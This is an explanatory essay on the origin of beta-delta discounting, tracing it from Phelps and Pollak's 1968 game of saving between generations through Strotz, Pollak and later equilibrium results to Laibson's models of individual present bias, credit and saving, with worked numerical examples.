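# Phelps and Pollak's saving game between generations and the origin of beta–delta discounting

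## What problem did Phelps and Pollak set out to solve?

Beta–delta discounting is a rule for weighing future benefits against present ones. Present benefits count in full, all later benefits are reduced by one common factor (beta), and each period of delay reduces them again by a second factor (delta). Economists now use the rule mostly to describe people who put off saving or quitting smoking, but it goes back to a paper about national saving. In *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, Phelps and Pollak (1968) treated a country's saving as a game between generations. Each generation cares about all its descendants but gives its own consumption an extra weight that none of those descendants would give it.

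Phelps and Pollak asked how much a nation should save for people not yet born. Whatever the living do not consume can become machines, buildings and roads, and much of the benefit goes to people who had no part in the decision. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, stressed that generations cannot, even in principle, settle such decisions through a bargain or a social contract. The present generation decides alone, guessing at what later generations will do.

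### Ramsey's planner and the golden rule

Frank Ramsey, a young Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, gave the first rigorous answer. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) imagined a community that lasts for ever and looked for the saving plan with the greatest total enjoyment over all time, counting later enjoyment as much as earlier enjoyment. His rule was that the amount saved per year, multiplied by the value of one more pound of spending, should equal the gap between the present rate of enjoyment and the highest attainable rate, which he called bliss. His example was a family with £500 a year. On his invented scale of enjoyment, bliss is 8 and spending £200 yields 3, which leaves a gap of 5. At that level of spending, another pound adds about one-sixtieth of a unit, so the family should save the remaining £300, since 300 sixtieths make 5. Ramsey conceded that this was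 far more than anyone would normally suggest. Few Cambridge economists of the 1930s found the paper convincing, according to Gaspard (2009), in *Ramsey's theory of National Saving*, and it was largely forgotten for about thirty-five years.

Ramsey assumed that the community's motives never change, which rules out a later generation selfishly spending what earlier ones saved. When he let his planner discount the future, he insisted on a constant rate because a varying one could make generations disagree. In his example, people in 1928 discount the next fifty years steeply and everything after that gently. They compare enjoyment in 2000 with enjoyment in 2050 at the gentle rate, but people alive in 2000 make the same comparison at the steep rate.

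Phelps's golden rule of 1961 uses a simpler test. Of all the saving rates a country could keep forever, the best is the one that gives the highest consumption per head in the long run, once capital per worker has settled. Phelps found that this rate equals capital's share of national income, so if the owners of capital receive a third of all income, the country should save a third. Each generation then saves for later ones at the rate it would have wanted earlier ones to save for it.

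The golden rule compares long-run states and ignores any sacrifice needed to move from one to another, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Edmund Phelps's Contributions to Macroeconomics* (2006), the background paper to his Nobel prize. Phelps showed in 1965 that a country that saves more than the rule requires can save less and let every generation consume more. In a country that saves too little to meet the rule, people now alive would have to consume less for the sake of later generations. Tjalling Koopmans and David Cass, two other growth theorists of the 1960s, accepted that the rule was golden in Phelps's sense but denied that it was optimal, according to the HET Website's *Neoclassical Optimal Growth*.

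The golden rule brings its benefits only if every later generation follows it. The encyclopedia entry *Golden Rule in Growth Models* lists unlimited influence over later generations' choices among the conditions, but nobody has such influence. Ramsey ensured that later generations would comply by assuming that motives never change, and Phelps did so by fixing the saving rate forever. Neither approach covers the case that matters here, in which a generation receives the capital, follows its own wishes and spends more of it.

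### Plans that later choosers will not keep

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz took up the case that Ramsey had excluded, though for one person rather than a nation. He considered someone who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time, gives each date a weight that depends on how far off it is, and may revise the plan at any moment. He asked whether the person would stick to the plan if nothing unexpected happened and no new information came to light.

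Strotz proved that a consumption plan that is best today will still be best later only if the weights on future dates fall by the same proportion in every period, so that a date *t* periods away has weight *k* to the power *t* for some constant *k*. In his example, someone in 1956 decides how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. If the discount rate is constant, the relative importance of those two years is the same when 1957 arrives, and the person confirms the earlier decision. With any other pattern of weights, their relative importance changes as they approach, and the plan that was best in 1956 is no longer best in 1957, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

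Strotz argued that a person who sees this coming can respond in two ways. One is precommitment, which means closing off later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz had his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest. When precommitment is not available, the person can turn to what Strotz called consistent planning, which means giving up on the ideal plan and looking for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

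He also gave an example with several people, which comes close to the later saving game. A group of brothers lives off an estate, and the oldest decides how to divide each year's proceeds. Each brother cares about all of them, but not equally, and everyone knows that the oldest surviving brother will die each year. The brother in charge knows that his successor will have different favourites. He can tie up the estate in an irrevocable trust, or be especially generous now to those who will soon be out of favour.

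Pollak's reply to Strotz, "Consistent Planning" (1968), appeared in the same volume of the *Review of Economic Studies* as the saving game, a few pages further on. Pollak kept Strotz's aim, to choose the best plan that later choosers will actually follow, but found the derivation faulty. In Strotz's solution the person at each moment divides a fixed amount within a very short interval and takes consumption outside that interval as settled. How much to leave for later never comes up, and for a saver that is the whole decision. A proper solution has to start from what later choosers will do with whatever reaches them. Pollak also separated the sophisticated planner, who foresees the later changes of mind, from the naive one, who makes a fresh plan each time and expects to keep it. (It is to Pollak that Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1973), in *Consistent Intertemporal Decision Making*, trace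 the word "naively" in this sense.)

Strotz had noticed another way to set up the problem, in which each chooser controls consumption for only one period. In a footnote, he judged it more complex and less fruitful, and said his work on it was unfinished. Phelps and Pollak's game has this form, with a generation as the chooser in each period.

### The preferences in the 1968 model

The generation now in charge ranks possible futures by the sum

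U = u(c₀) + β[δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + δ³u(c₃) + …]

Here c₀ is the present generation's consumption, c₁ its child's, c₂ its grandchild's, and so on without end. The function u converts consumption into well-being and is the same for everyone. Delta (δ), normally between 0 and 1, is the ratio of each future generation's weight to the weight of the future generation before it. Beta (β) multiplies the weights of all future generations. The weights are therefore 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. When the child takes over, it uses the same formula with its own consumption as c₀.

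Laibson used the letters β and δ in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), where he applied the formula to a single person, and most later work follows him. Older notation can mislead. Fels and Zeckhauser's *Perfect and total altruism across the generations* (2008), which draws heavily on their 1968 draft, uses δ for Laibson's β and λ for his δ. In that literature, "δ = 1" means β = 1 in today's notation.

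Phelps and Pollak called altruism perfect when β equals 1. By their definition, quoted by Fels and Zeckhauser, a perfectly altruistic generation weighs its own consumption against its child's just as it weighs any later generation's against the next one's. It can still care less about its descendants than about itself. With β = 1 and δ = ½, for example, it gives its child half its own weight and its grandchild a quarter. Its altruism is still perfect because the child will agree about how to treat the grandchild. Ramsey's undiscounted planner is the special case in which β and δ both equal 1. When β is below 1, altruism is imperfect and the generations disagree.

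Setting both factors to ½ shows how. Each row below gives the weights of one generation.

| Generation judging | Founder's consumption | Child's | Grandchild's | Great-grandchild's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Child | – | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Grandchild | – | – | 1 | 1/4 |

The founder weighs the child's consumption against the grandchild's at 2 to 1, while the child weighs them at 4 to 1. If the child could give up one unit of well-being to provide the grandchild with three, the founder would count a loss of 1/4 and a gain of 3/8, and would want the child to do it. The child would count a loss of 1 and a gain of 3/4, and would refuse. In general, the founder's ratio is 1/δ and the child's is 1/(βδ), so the two agree only if β is 1. In the table, the founder and child both weigh the grandchild against the great-grandchild at 2 to 1, but the grandchild, once in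 charge, weighs them at 4 to 1, so every generation wants its successors to save more than they will want to.

The obvious reason for β to be below 1 is selfishness, but Arrow also gave a moral one. People may accept that all generations deserve equal treatment and still deny that they must sacrifice themselves completely to that duty. A generation that thinks this way gives itself extra weight and treats its descendants alike, so β is below 1 and δ is at or near 1. Arrow saw support in a 1994 survey by Maureen Cropper and colleagues, whose respondents gave benefits a hundred years away only slightly more weight than benefits two hundred years away. That fits a δ close to 1, but it is weaker evidence about β, which represents the drop in weight between the present and all later periods.

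Fels and Zeckhauser derived the same weights from a fuller kind of altruism. In the 1968 formula, a generation cares about its descendants' consumption but not about their concern for their own children. Fels and Zeckhauser let each generation care about its descendants' whole well-being, including that concern. For example, a generation might give its child's whole well-being a weight of 1/4, its grandchild's 1/16, its great-grandchild's 1/64, and so on. The grandchild's consumption then counts twice, once directly (1/16) and once because the child cares about it (1/4 of 1/4, or 1/16), for a total of 1/8. Continuing the calculation gives 1, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, which is the founder's row in the table. In their set-up β is always below 1, and they concluded that perfect altruism is incompatible with this fuller kind. Their conclusion depends on each generation caring directly about descendants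 beyond its child. If parents care about their child's whole well-being and directly about nobody further on, the weights are 1, δ, δ² and so on, and altruism is perfect.

### Why "second-best"

If the founding generation could fix the saving of all its descendants, it would do so on its own terms, at 2 to 1 in the example. That would be its first-best plan. It cannot carry the plan out, because the child decides how much to save after inheriting the wealth. Economists call an outcome second-best when it is the best available after some condition of the ideal has failed. Here the missing condition is commitment, the power to bind later generations. The founder can therefore decide only how much to pass on, given what the child and all who follow will do with whatever they receive.

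Arrow stated the restriction as "no one generation controls the future". If investments are short-lived, or if heirs can reverse them, a generation determines only how much capital its immediate successor starts with. (Works that heirs cannot run down would give it a little more power.) Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2015) similarly describe the 1968 paper as an analysis of second-best capital accumulation by generations that do not overlap, and note that future policies can undo the effect of current ones. Each successor faces the same problem with the next generation, so no generation can work out its own best saving without a view of what the others will save. This is why the 1968 paper's title refers to a "game-equilibrium", which is a set of saving rules in which each generation's rule is best for it, given the rules of the others.

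### Two utility functions

Calculating how much a generation saves under these preferences requires a specific form for u. The easiest choice is the logarithm, u(c) = ln c. Equal percentage gains in consumption then add the same well-being for every generation, so doubling a poor generation's consumption adds as much as doubling a rich one's. The value of one extra unit is 1/c, which halves each time consumption doubles.

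Logarithmic utility belongs to a wider family with constant relative risk aversion. The other members have the form u(c) = c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where θ (theta) is a positive number other than 1, and they approach the logarithmic case as θ approaches 1. An extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−θ), so if θ is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter. The family's name comes from the study of gambles: a person with this utility function would give up the same fraction of wealth to avoid a given percentage risk, whether rich or poor. The saving game as set out here has no gambles, and θ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as a generation gets richer.

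The best saving rate depends heavily on θ. For Ramsey's case of no discounting, with a constant return on capital and θ above 1, Arrow reported that the best plan saves a fraction 1/θ of income. Estimates put θ at 1.5 or less, so the plan would save at least two-thirds of income, which Arrow called an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". As θ falls towards 1, the fraction rises towards the whole of income, so logarithmic utility, where θ equals 1, requires some discounting. Both utility functions suit the saving game because, if output is proportional to capital, a generation that inherits twice the wealth faces the same problem at twice the size and has no reason to pass on a different fraction.

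## How much does each generation save, and could all of them do better?

In the 1968 game, infinitely many generations move one after another. Each inherits wealth W, chooses an amount c to consume, and leaves the rest to grow. The next generation inherits R × (W − c), where R is the gross return. With R = 3, every unit left behind becomes three. All generations use the beta–delta weights, and none can bind its successors. Laibson (1996), in *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy*, applied the same rules to the successive selves of one person, and the mathematics is the same.

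### The equilibrium saving share

Suppose utility is logarithmic and the founder expects every later generation to pass on a fixed fraction of whatever it inherits. If the founder leaves x, the child starts with Rx. Doubling x then doubles the consumption of every descendant, so the logarithm of each descendant's consumption is ln x plus a term that the founder cannot influence. Leaving those terms out, the founder chooses x to maximise

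ln(W − x) + β(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) ln x

The sum in brackets equals δ/(1 − δ). One more unit left to the child costs the founder 1/(W − x) in well-being from its own consumption and brings βδ/(1 − δ) × 1/x through its descendants. At the best x the two are equal, and solving for x/W gives the saving share:

s = βδ/(1 − δ + βδ)

The founder's best share doesn't depend on the return R or on the fixed fractions that later generations save. If every generation saves this share, none has a reason to change, so it is an equilibrium. The share equals δ when β = 1 and is smaller when β is lower. If β and δ are both ½, each generation saves a third, whereas perfect altruists with the same δ would save half.

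For the wider family of utility functions, with θ measuring how fast extra consumption loses its value, the share consumed, λ = 1 − s, solves

λ = 1 − (δR^(1−θ))^(1/θ) × [1 − (1−β)λ]^(1/θ)

Laibson derived this equation and credited Phelps and Pollak with the corresponding equilibrium of the infinite game. The term in square brackets reflects the disagreement between generations. The child consumes λ of each extra unit it receives and passes on 1 − λ. At the margin the child values the two uses equally, but the founder doesn't share the child's bias towards its own consumption, and so values a unit passed on 1/β times as much as a unit consumed. The founder therefore gives the consumed part a weight of β and the rest a weight of 1, for a total of 1 − (1−β)λ. When θ is 1, the equation reduces to the logarithmic result. When θ is above 1, a higher return lowers the share saved, because it makes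 heirs richer and they gain less from extra wealth.

### What happens if everyone saves more

With β = δ = ½, R = 3 and initial wealth of 1, every generation saves a third of its wealth in equilibrium. The return triples what is saved, so wealth stays at 1 forever and each generation consumes two-thirds. If all generations instead save a share s, consumption *t* generations after the founder is (1 − s)(3s)^t, and the founder's weighted sum of utilities is 1.5 ln(1 − s) + ln(3s). The table compares this with cases in which the founder and its successors save different shares.

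| Founder saves | All later generations save | Founder's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 (equilibrium) | −0.608 |
| 0.4 | 1/3 | −0.622 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.584 |
| 1/3 | 0.4 | −0.570 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.634 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | −0.549 |

If the founder alone raises its saving from a third to 0.4, its utility falls by 0.014. If its successors also save 0.4, that adds 0.038 to the founder's utility, because it wants them to save more than they would choose to. The founder is therefore better off when every generation saves 0.4. Its successors gain for the same reason, and they also inherit more. The child starts with 1.2 and the grandchild with 1.44, instead of 1 each. But no generation would make the change by itself, because each does best by saving a third whatever the others do.

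The founder is worse off if every generation's saving rises to one half, because its own consumption drops from two-thirds to a half and its descendants' extra saving does not make up for that. The child already gains, because it inherits 1.5. The founder would choose one half for its successors if it could bind them while saving only a third itself, as in the last row.

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Phelps and Pollak showed that a generation does not benefit from being made to save more on its own, but can benefit if its descendants must save more too. The argument is strongest for small changes. In equilibrium the founder already saves the share that is best for it, so a slight change in that share barely lowers its welfare, while each successor's extra saving raises the founder's welfare in proportion to the amount saved. The gain does not come from eliminating waste.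 With wealth of 1 and a return of 3, consuming two-thirds in every generation uses up everything available, so some generation must consume less if others are to consume more.

Laibson proved that the saving share a founder would choose for everyone, itself included, is always above the equilibrium share and makes every generation better off. The founder chooses it because it gains from it, and each successor gains too because it ranks common shares in the same way and also starts richer. In the example, that share is 0.4. The share the founder would choose for its successors alone is higher still, and if β is low enough, imposing it on everyone makes the founder worse off. With less extreme values, imposing it can benefit everyone, as it does when β = 0.6, δ = 0.99, θ = 3 and the return is about 4%. The equilibrium saving rate is then 13.3% of income (which means consuming about 3.4% of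 wealth each period), while the founder would choose 24.1% for everyone or 24.6% for its successors alone.

### The generation before the first

John Lane and Tapan Mitra objected to comparisons of this kind in *On Nash Equilibrium Programs of Capital Accumulation under Altruistic Preferences* (1981). The founder's parent chose how much to leave the founder, expecting the founder to consume a certain amount. A plan that starts by cutting the founder's consumption may leave that parent worse off than it expected, and a comparison that begins with the founder leaves out this loss. Their objection concerned the kind of model that Partha Dasgupta had discussed in 1974, in which each generation cares only about its own consumption and its child's.

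In such a model the objection succeeds. Suppose each generation gives its child's logarithmic utility half the weight of its own, with R = 3 and wealth of 1 as before. Each again saves a third and consumes two-thirds. Now suppose the founder gives up 0.01 units and the child consumes all of the resulting 0.03. The founder loses about 0.015 in utility from its own consumption and gains about 0.0225 through the child. The child also gains, and everyone after it consumes what they would have anyway. In equilibrium the founder does not make this transfer, because the child would save a third of the extra and the founder would only break even. The equilibrium is therefore not Pareto optimal in the usual sense. But the founder's parent would lose from the transfer, because it cares about the founder's consumption and not about that of the founder's child. Bernheim and Ray (1987) reached the matching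 general result in *Economic Growth With Intergenerational Altruism*. Under certain natural conditions, equilibria of their growth model are efficient and "modified Pareto optimal", though never Pareto optimal in the traditional sense.

In the 1968 model, the founder's parent cares about the founder and all later generations, weighting them in the proportions 1, δ, δ² and so on. In the example, consumption weighted this way is worth −0.811 when everyone saves a third and −0.657 when everyone saves 0.4, so the parent would prefer the higher rate. Every earlier ancestor would too, since they all weight these generations in the same proportions. The founder consumes less, but the gain from later descendants' consumption more than makes up for this in the parent's eyes. The objection is therefore sound for altruism that reaches only one generation ahead, but it does not overturn the gain in the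 example.

In a related model, Ray (1987), in *Nonpaternalistic intergenerational altruism*, studied generations that care about their descendants' overall well-being, and found equilibria so wasteful that everyone could consume more at every date. Such waste can occur only if people care about the well-being of descendants beyond their immediate successor.

### Can the better outcome last?

The obvious way to reach 0.4 is compulsion, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences described the result as a "paternalistic" argument for forced saving. But a saving law helps the founder only if later governments keep it. *Equilibrium Welfare and Government Policy with Quasi-Geometric Discounting* (Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith, 2002) found that, in a related economy, a benevolent government that cannot commit to future tax rates ends up taxing capital, which leaves people worse off than with no government.

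Generations might save more without a law if each based its saving on what earlier ones did. Suppose each saves 0.4 of its wealth as long as all its predecessors have, and a third once any of them has lapsed. If a generation with wealth of 1 lapses, its best choice is to save a third. All its successors then do the same, and its utility is −0.608. Complying gives it −0.584, so it complies. Greater or smaller wealth shifts both figures equally, so the choice stays the same. Later generations would carry out the threat, since saving a third is each one's best choice when the others do so. The same reasoning supports any common share from a third up to about 0.47, where complying and lapsing give equal utility.

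Harsher threats support still more. Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin report in *Self-Control, Saving, and the Low Asset Trap* (1999) that Laibson showed in *Self-Control and Saving* (1994) that if utility has no lower bound, generally any feasible path of consumption can be an equilibrium. Logarithmic utility is one example, because it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Whether generations save too little therefore depends on which equilibrium they are in. If they already save 0.4 for fear of setting off a collapse, a further rise by all of them would hurt the founder.

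Bernheim and colleagues computed the possible outcomes for a saver with a regular income and a borrowing limit when utility does have a floor. In their simulations, below a certain level of assets the only equilibrium was to run them down completely. Above that level, the threat of a collapse could sustain or increase wealth. A poor saver and a rich one with identical preferences could therefore end up with very different levels of wealth.

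All of this requires a game without a known end. If there is a last generation, it consumes everything, whatever its ancestors did. In the example, the generation before it gives its only heir a weight of βδ = ¼ and so saves a fifth. The generations before that, in reverse order, save 3/11, 7/23 and 15/47, and the shares approach a third. No generation can promise to reward high saving or threaten to punish low saving, because each successor's choice is already settled. Laibson proved that the finite game always has exactly one equilibrium of this kind, in which past conduct has no influence, and that its saving share approaches the solution of the general equation as the number of generations grows.

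That is a reason to treat the one-third outcome as the standard case, but not a decisive one, because the backward calculation needs a last generation that everyone can identify in advance. If each generation expects that another will probably follow, the calculation has no starting point, even if the line is certain to end some day.

### Many equilibria without any memory

Economists often exclude threats by considering only Markov equilibria, in which saving depends on current wealth and not on how earlier generations behaved. Krusell and Smith still found a continuum of these equilibria in the infinite game, in *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting* (1999, final version 2003).

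Krusell and Smith's saving rules look like staircases. Suppose the steps are at wealth levels of 98, 99, 99.5, 99.75 and so on, getting closer together as they approach 100. A generation that inherits at least 98 but less than 99 leaves enough for its child to have exactly 99. The child leaves enough for the grandchild to have 99.5, and wealth keeps rising towards 100 without passing it. Krusell and Smith chose the steps so that a generation with wealth exactly at one of them is indifferent between leaving its heir at the same level and raising it to the next.

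Suppose the parent leaves slightly more than the rule requires, so that the child has 99.1. The child still leaves enough for 99.5 and consumes all the extra. Consumption is almost level near the top, so each unit the parent gives up is worth only βδR to it, and it refuses if βδR is below 1. If the parent leaves slightly less, the child has 98.9 and drops back a step, and every later generation follows one step behind. The child hardly minds, because at the edge it is indifferent between the two levels, but the parent does, because it puts less weight than the child does on the child's consumption relative to that of later generations. The parent therefore leaves just enough to keep the child on the higher step. With β = 1 the parent would be as indifferent as the child, and the construction would fail.

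Staircases of this kind exist when the return lies between 1 + (1−δ)/(βδ) and 1/(βδ). For β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the range is 1.017 to 1.684, or annual returns of roughly 0.06% to 1.75% over a thirty-year generation. With both factors at ½, the range is 3 to 4, so the earlier example, with R = 3, is excluded because it equals the lower limit. At R = 3.5, everyone still saves a third in the ordinary equilibrium and wealth grows by a sixth each generation without end, whereas on a staircase wealth stops growing.

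Many levels of wealth can be the top of a staircase, many staircases lead to each top, and wealth can converge to different levels from the same starting point. Krusell and Smith concluded that theory cannot rule out two identical savers making different choices in the same situation. *Being serious about non-commitment* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2006) suggests that switching to continuous time does not by itself determine the long-run level of wealth when discounting is non-constant.

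### Choosing among the equilibria

One response to multiple equilibria is to change the model so that only one remains. Harris and Laibson (2012), in *Instantaneous Gratification*, shrank the specially weighted present to an instant and obtained a unique equilibrium, even over an infinite horizon. This limit is natural for a person tempted from moment to moment but suits generations less well, because the present that each generation favours lasts a working lifetime.

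Another response is to ask which threats are believable. After a lapse, the return to saving a third hurts the generations that carry it out, and the next generation might prefer to forget the lapse and start again at 0.4. If everyone expects that, the threat deters nobody. *Organizational Equilibrium with Capital* (Bassetto, Huo and Ríos-Rull, 2018) compares the different conclusions game theorists have drawn. Narayana Kocherlakota's 1996 test lets each player restart from whichever of the game's equilibrium strategies it likes best, so a lapse cannot lead to lower payoffs afterwards. Geir Asheim's 1997 test allows a change of plan only if all later players benefit too, and far more equilibria pass it.

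Bassetto and colleagues adapted Kocherlakota's idea to games in which wealth carries over from one generation to the next. They set aside the part of utility that comes from inherited wealth and judged a plan only by the share each generation saves. A plan passes if, on that measure, no generation would prefer to restart it from the beginning and the founder would not gain by leaving its child to start it. Among the plans that pass, they chose the one that is best for the founder.

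An immediate move to 40% saving fails the requirement about waiting. If the child will start the plan anyway, the founder does better to save a third and leave the start to the child, which gives it a utility of −0.570 instead of −0.584. The plan must therefore start at a rate low enough that the founder gains nothing by waiting. In the example, their formula has the founder save about 36.5%, the child 37.3%, the grandchild 37.8%, and later generations ever closer to 40%. The founder's utility is −0.584, exactly what it would get if everyone saved 40% from the outset, because its gain from saving a little less is offset by its loss from its heirs saving less. Saving never reaches the 50% that the founder would have imposed on its heirs.

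## How did a model of generations become a model of one person?

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) write in *Present Bias* that the beta–delta formula took hold in economics only after David Laibson applied it to individuals in his 1994 dissertation. George Akerlof had used a similar model in 1991 to explain procrastination. The people in his model gave extra weight to immediate effort and weighed all later periods equally, which amounts to the 1968 formula with δ equal to 1. Akerlof attributed the extra weight to the vividness of present costs and assumed that people do not expect to feel the same way tomorrow.

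Laibson kept the weights of the 1968 game and the rule that no player can bind the next, but his players are one person's successive selves, each of which controls spending for a single period. He gave the game a last period because the infinite game has many equilibria. For Phelps and Pollak, β measured how far a generation favours itself over its descendants. Laibson instead justified setting β below 1 with experiments on animals and people, in which a reward lost much of its value over the first short delay and little over later ones.

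The assumption that people can't commit their later selves to a saving plan also needed a new defence, because a living person can sign contracts. Laibson argued that later selves could undo them. Someone might hand all their savings to one bank and tell it to pay the money out slowly, but a later self could borrow from another bank against the promised payments.

*Intertemporal Choice Theory*, a lecture by Laibson (2018), illustrates the conflict between selves with β at ½ and δ at 1. Exercise lowers well-being by 6 units on the day and raises it by 8 later. Exercising today is worth −6 + ½ × 8 = −2, so the person stays at home. Exercising tomorrow is worth ½ × (−6 + 8) = 1, so the person plans to go then, but puts it off again when the day comes. A naive person joins the gym and never goes, while a sophisticated one foresees this and does not join.

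In 1999, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin wrote about "present-biased preferences" and showed how much foresight can matter. Laibson illustrates their point with a job that takes 1 unit of effort today, grows by half each day, and is due in ten days. With β at ½, doing it tomorrow feels like 0.75 units, so the naive person waits, reasons the same way every day, and finally does it for about 58 units. The sophisticated person works back from the deadline. A delay of one day is always tempting, but a delay of two days feels like 1.125 units, which is worse than starting now. The sophisticated person would therefore do the job on day ten if it were still undone, and likewise on day eight, day six and so on back to today, so they do it today.

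### The hyperbola and its approximation

Psychologists had fitted a different curve to the experiments. In the curve's simplest form, a reward delayed by *D* is worth its immediate value divided by 1 + *kD*, where *k* measures impatience. The curve is a hyperbola, and economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. Value falls by a large proportion at first and by smaller and smaller proportions later. Under ordinary (exponential) discounting, with weights of 1, δ, δ² and so on, it falls by the same proportion every period.

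Laibson started from a more general hyperbola, which gives an event *t* periods away a weight of (1 + αt)^(−γ/α), and used the beta–delta weights to imitate it. The parameters he plotted in 1997 give these values:

| Weight on an event after | 1 period | 10 periods | 50 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola (α = 100,000, γ = 5,000) | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Beta–delta (β = 0.6, δ = 0.99) | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
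| Exponential (δ = 0.97) | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The first two curves both drop by about 40% in the first period and then flatten. The hyperbola's rate of decline keeps falling, while the beta–delta curve's rate drops once and then stays at 1% a period. The beta–delta curve therefore matches the hyperbola well at short delays and poorly at long ones. However, the beta–delta weights keep most of the convenient mathematics of exponential discounting, which is why Laibson called them "quasi-hyperbolic".

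### Golden eggs

In 1997 Laibson gave the consumer in his model a limited form of commitment. The consumer owns a liquid asset, which can be spent at once, and an illiquid asset that earns the same return. If the consumer decides to sell the illiquid asset or borrow against it, the cash arrives one period later. Like the goose that laid golden eggs, this asset is valuable over time but hard to turn into cash immediately. Houses, pensions and small businesses are examples, and Laibson calculated that such assets made up more than two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion that American households held at the end of 1994.

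Each self first spends what it wants from its wages and liquid savings. It then divides the remaining wealth between the two assets, which determines how much cash the next self will have in addition to that self's wages. It can't force the next self to save out of wages, because American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties whose only purpose is to make someone keep a promise.

Consumption follows income in the model because of that limit. In Laibson's example, wages alternate between 1 in good years and 0.8 in lean years, apart from steady growth, and the consumer owns assets worth about three years' income. Each good-year self sets aside some liquid savings for the next lean year, which raises spending in that year to about 0.92. In good years the consumer spends 1.

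Earlier selves would like to smooth spending by moving some of it from good years to lean ones. With logarithmic utility, they value the benefit of saving a unit in a good year at about 1.09 times the well-being lost that year. The good-year self multiplies that benefit by β, which is 0.6 here, so it values the benefit at only about 0.65 times the loss and spends everything. Its predecessor has left it no liquid savings but cannot lock up wages before they arrive. As a result, a predictable 1% change in income goes with a change of about 0.4% in consumption, even though the consumer is wealthy enough to smooth it out.

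The model also offers an explanation for why, as the economist Richard Thaler had described, people spend a bonus at once but hardly react when their shares rise in value. The current self spends every extra unit of cash, but a small rise in the value of its illiquid asset does not change its spending, because the self cannot reach that money in time.

### When easier credit does harm

Suppose a new kind of loan lets the consumer borrow against the illiquid asset instantly. The current self gains, because it can spend more. But all later selves can do the same, and the current self wanted to restrain them. Laibson estimated the balance by asking what one-off payment would persuade the current self to accept the change. Before it, the interest rate is 4% and the economy's capital is worth three years' output, whatever the value of β. (A decision to draw on the illiquid asset affects only later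 periods, and β does not alter their weights relative to one another.)

| β | Long-run interest rate with instant credit | Long-run capital, in years of output | Payment needed, as % of a year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7.0% | 2.40 | 29.5 |
| 0.6 | 5.3% | 2.70 | 9.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.5% | 2.88 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 4.0% | 3.00 | 0 |

If β is close enough to zero, the consumer prefers instant credit, because the pleasure of spending almost everything now outweighs the rest. The calculation also leaves out emergencies, when quick access to money is useful.

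Laibson suggested that this process helped to lower American saving. The share of families with a general-purpose credit card rose from 16% in 1970 to 54% in 1989, and personal saving fell from an average of 7.3% of disposable income in 1946–1984 to 5.3% in 1985–1994. The timing fits, but many other things changed in those years. The popularity of illiquid assets also does not show that people want to restrain themselves. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that such assets usually pay a higher return, so naive savers would buy them too. Laibson himself conceded in a 2018 lecture that people seldom pay for commitment itself.

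In 1999, Bernheim and colleagues challenged the claim about credit, using their model of a saver who faces a borrowing limit and keeps to a plan for fear that a lapse would lead to a collapse of self-control. They took the idea of such self-imposed threats from the psychiatrist George Ainslie, who argued that people control themselves with personal rules such as "never eat dessert" and treat each breach as a sign of how they will behave in future. A higher borrowing limit makes a lapse more tempting, but it also strengthens the threat, because the consumer can borrow more afterwards. In their simulations, raising the limit lowered the level of assets at which self-control became possible, but people still below that level saved less than before.

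Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin later proved in *Poverty and Self-Control* (2015) that such a threshold exists whenever the consumer can build up wealth from some starting levels but not others. By the same logic, a locked savings account can backfire for people who already control themselves, because it softens the consequences of a lapse. In the 2013 version of the paper, they therefore favour accounts that lock up savings until the owner reaches a target and then release everything.

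The two results do not contradict each other, because the models assume different means of self-control. In Laibson's model, consumers rely on locked-up assets to limit their spending, and credit removes that limit. In the other model, no assets are locked up. Consumers rely on personal rules, and credit makes the punishment for lapses harsher. Such rules cannot work in Laibson's model because its known last period rules out the threats they depend on. Which effect of credit is larger depends on whether people control themselves mainly through locked-up assets or through personal rules, and theory alone cannot settle that.

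### Why spending alone does not reveal β

In his 1996 paper, Laibson warned that beta–delta discounting can look like ordinary discounting in records of saving. If β = 0.6, δ = 0.99, θ = 3 and the return is 4%, the consumer's spending grows by about 0.5% a year. An ordinary discounter with a single factor of 0.977 would choose exactly the same path. An economist who assumed ordinary discounting would conclude that this consumer values next year at 97.7% of this year, when the true figure is β times δ, or 59%.

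The reason is that the bracketed term in the general equation for the saving share, 1 − (1−β)λ, is close to 1 even though β is only 0.6. The next self consumes only about 3.4% of each extra unit it receives, so λ is 0.034. The effective factor is δ times the bracketed term, which is 0.99 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.034), or 0.977.

Laibson proposed a test based on how spending responds to interest rates, such as by comparing countries that tax capital differently. For an ordinary discounter, a rise of one percentage point in the return raises consumption growth by 1/θ points. For a beta–delta consumer with θ above 1, the response is smaller, because a higher return also raises the share of wealth that each self consumes, which lowers the effective discount factor. The test requires a separate measure of θ, based on people's attitudes to risk, and Laibson acknowledged that economists disagreed about the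 evidence.

Combining different kinds of choices is more informative. O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend pairing decisions between the present and the future, which depend heavily on β, with decisions between two future dates, which depend mainly on δ. Credit-card borrowing and retirement saving are one such pair. Another is how hard an unemployed person searches for work and the lowest wage they would accept.

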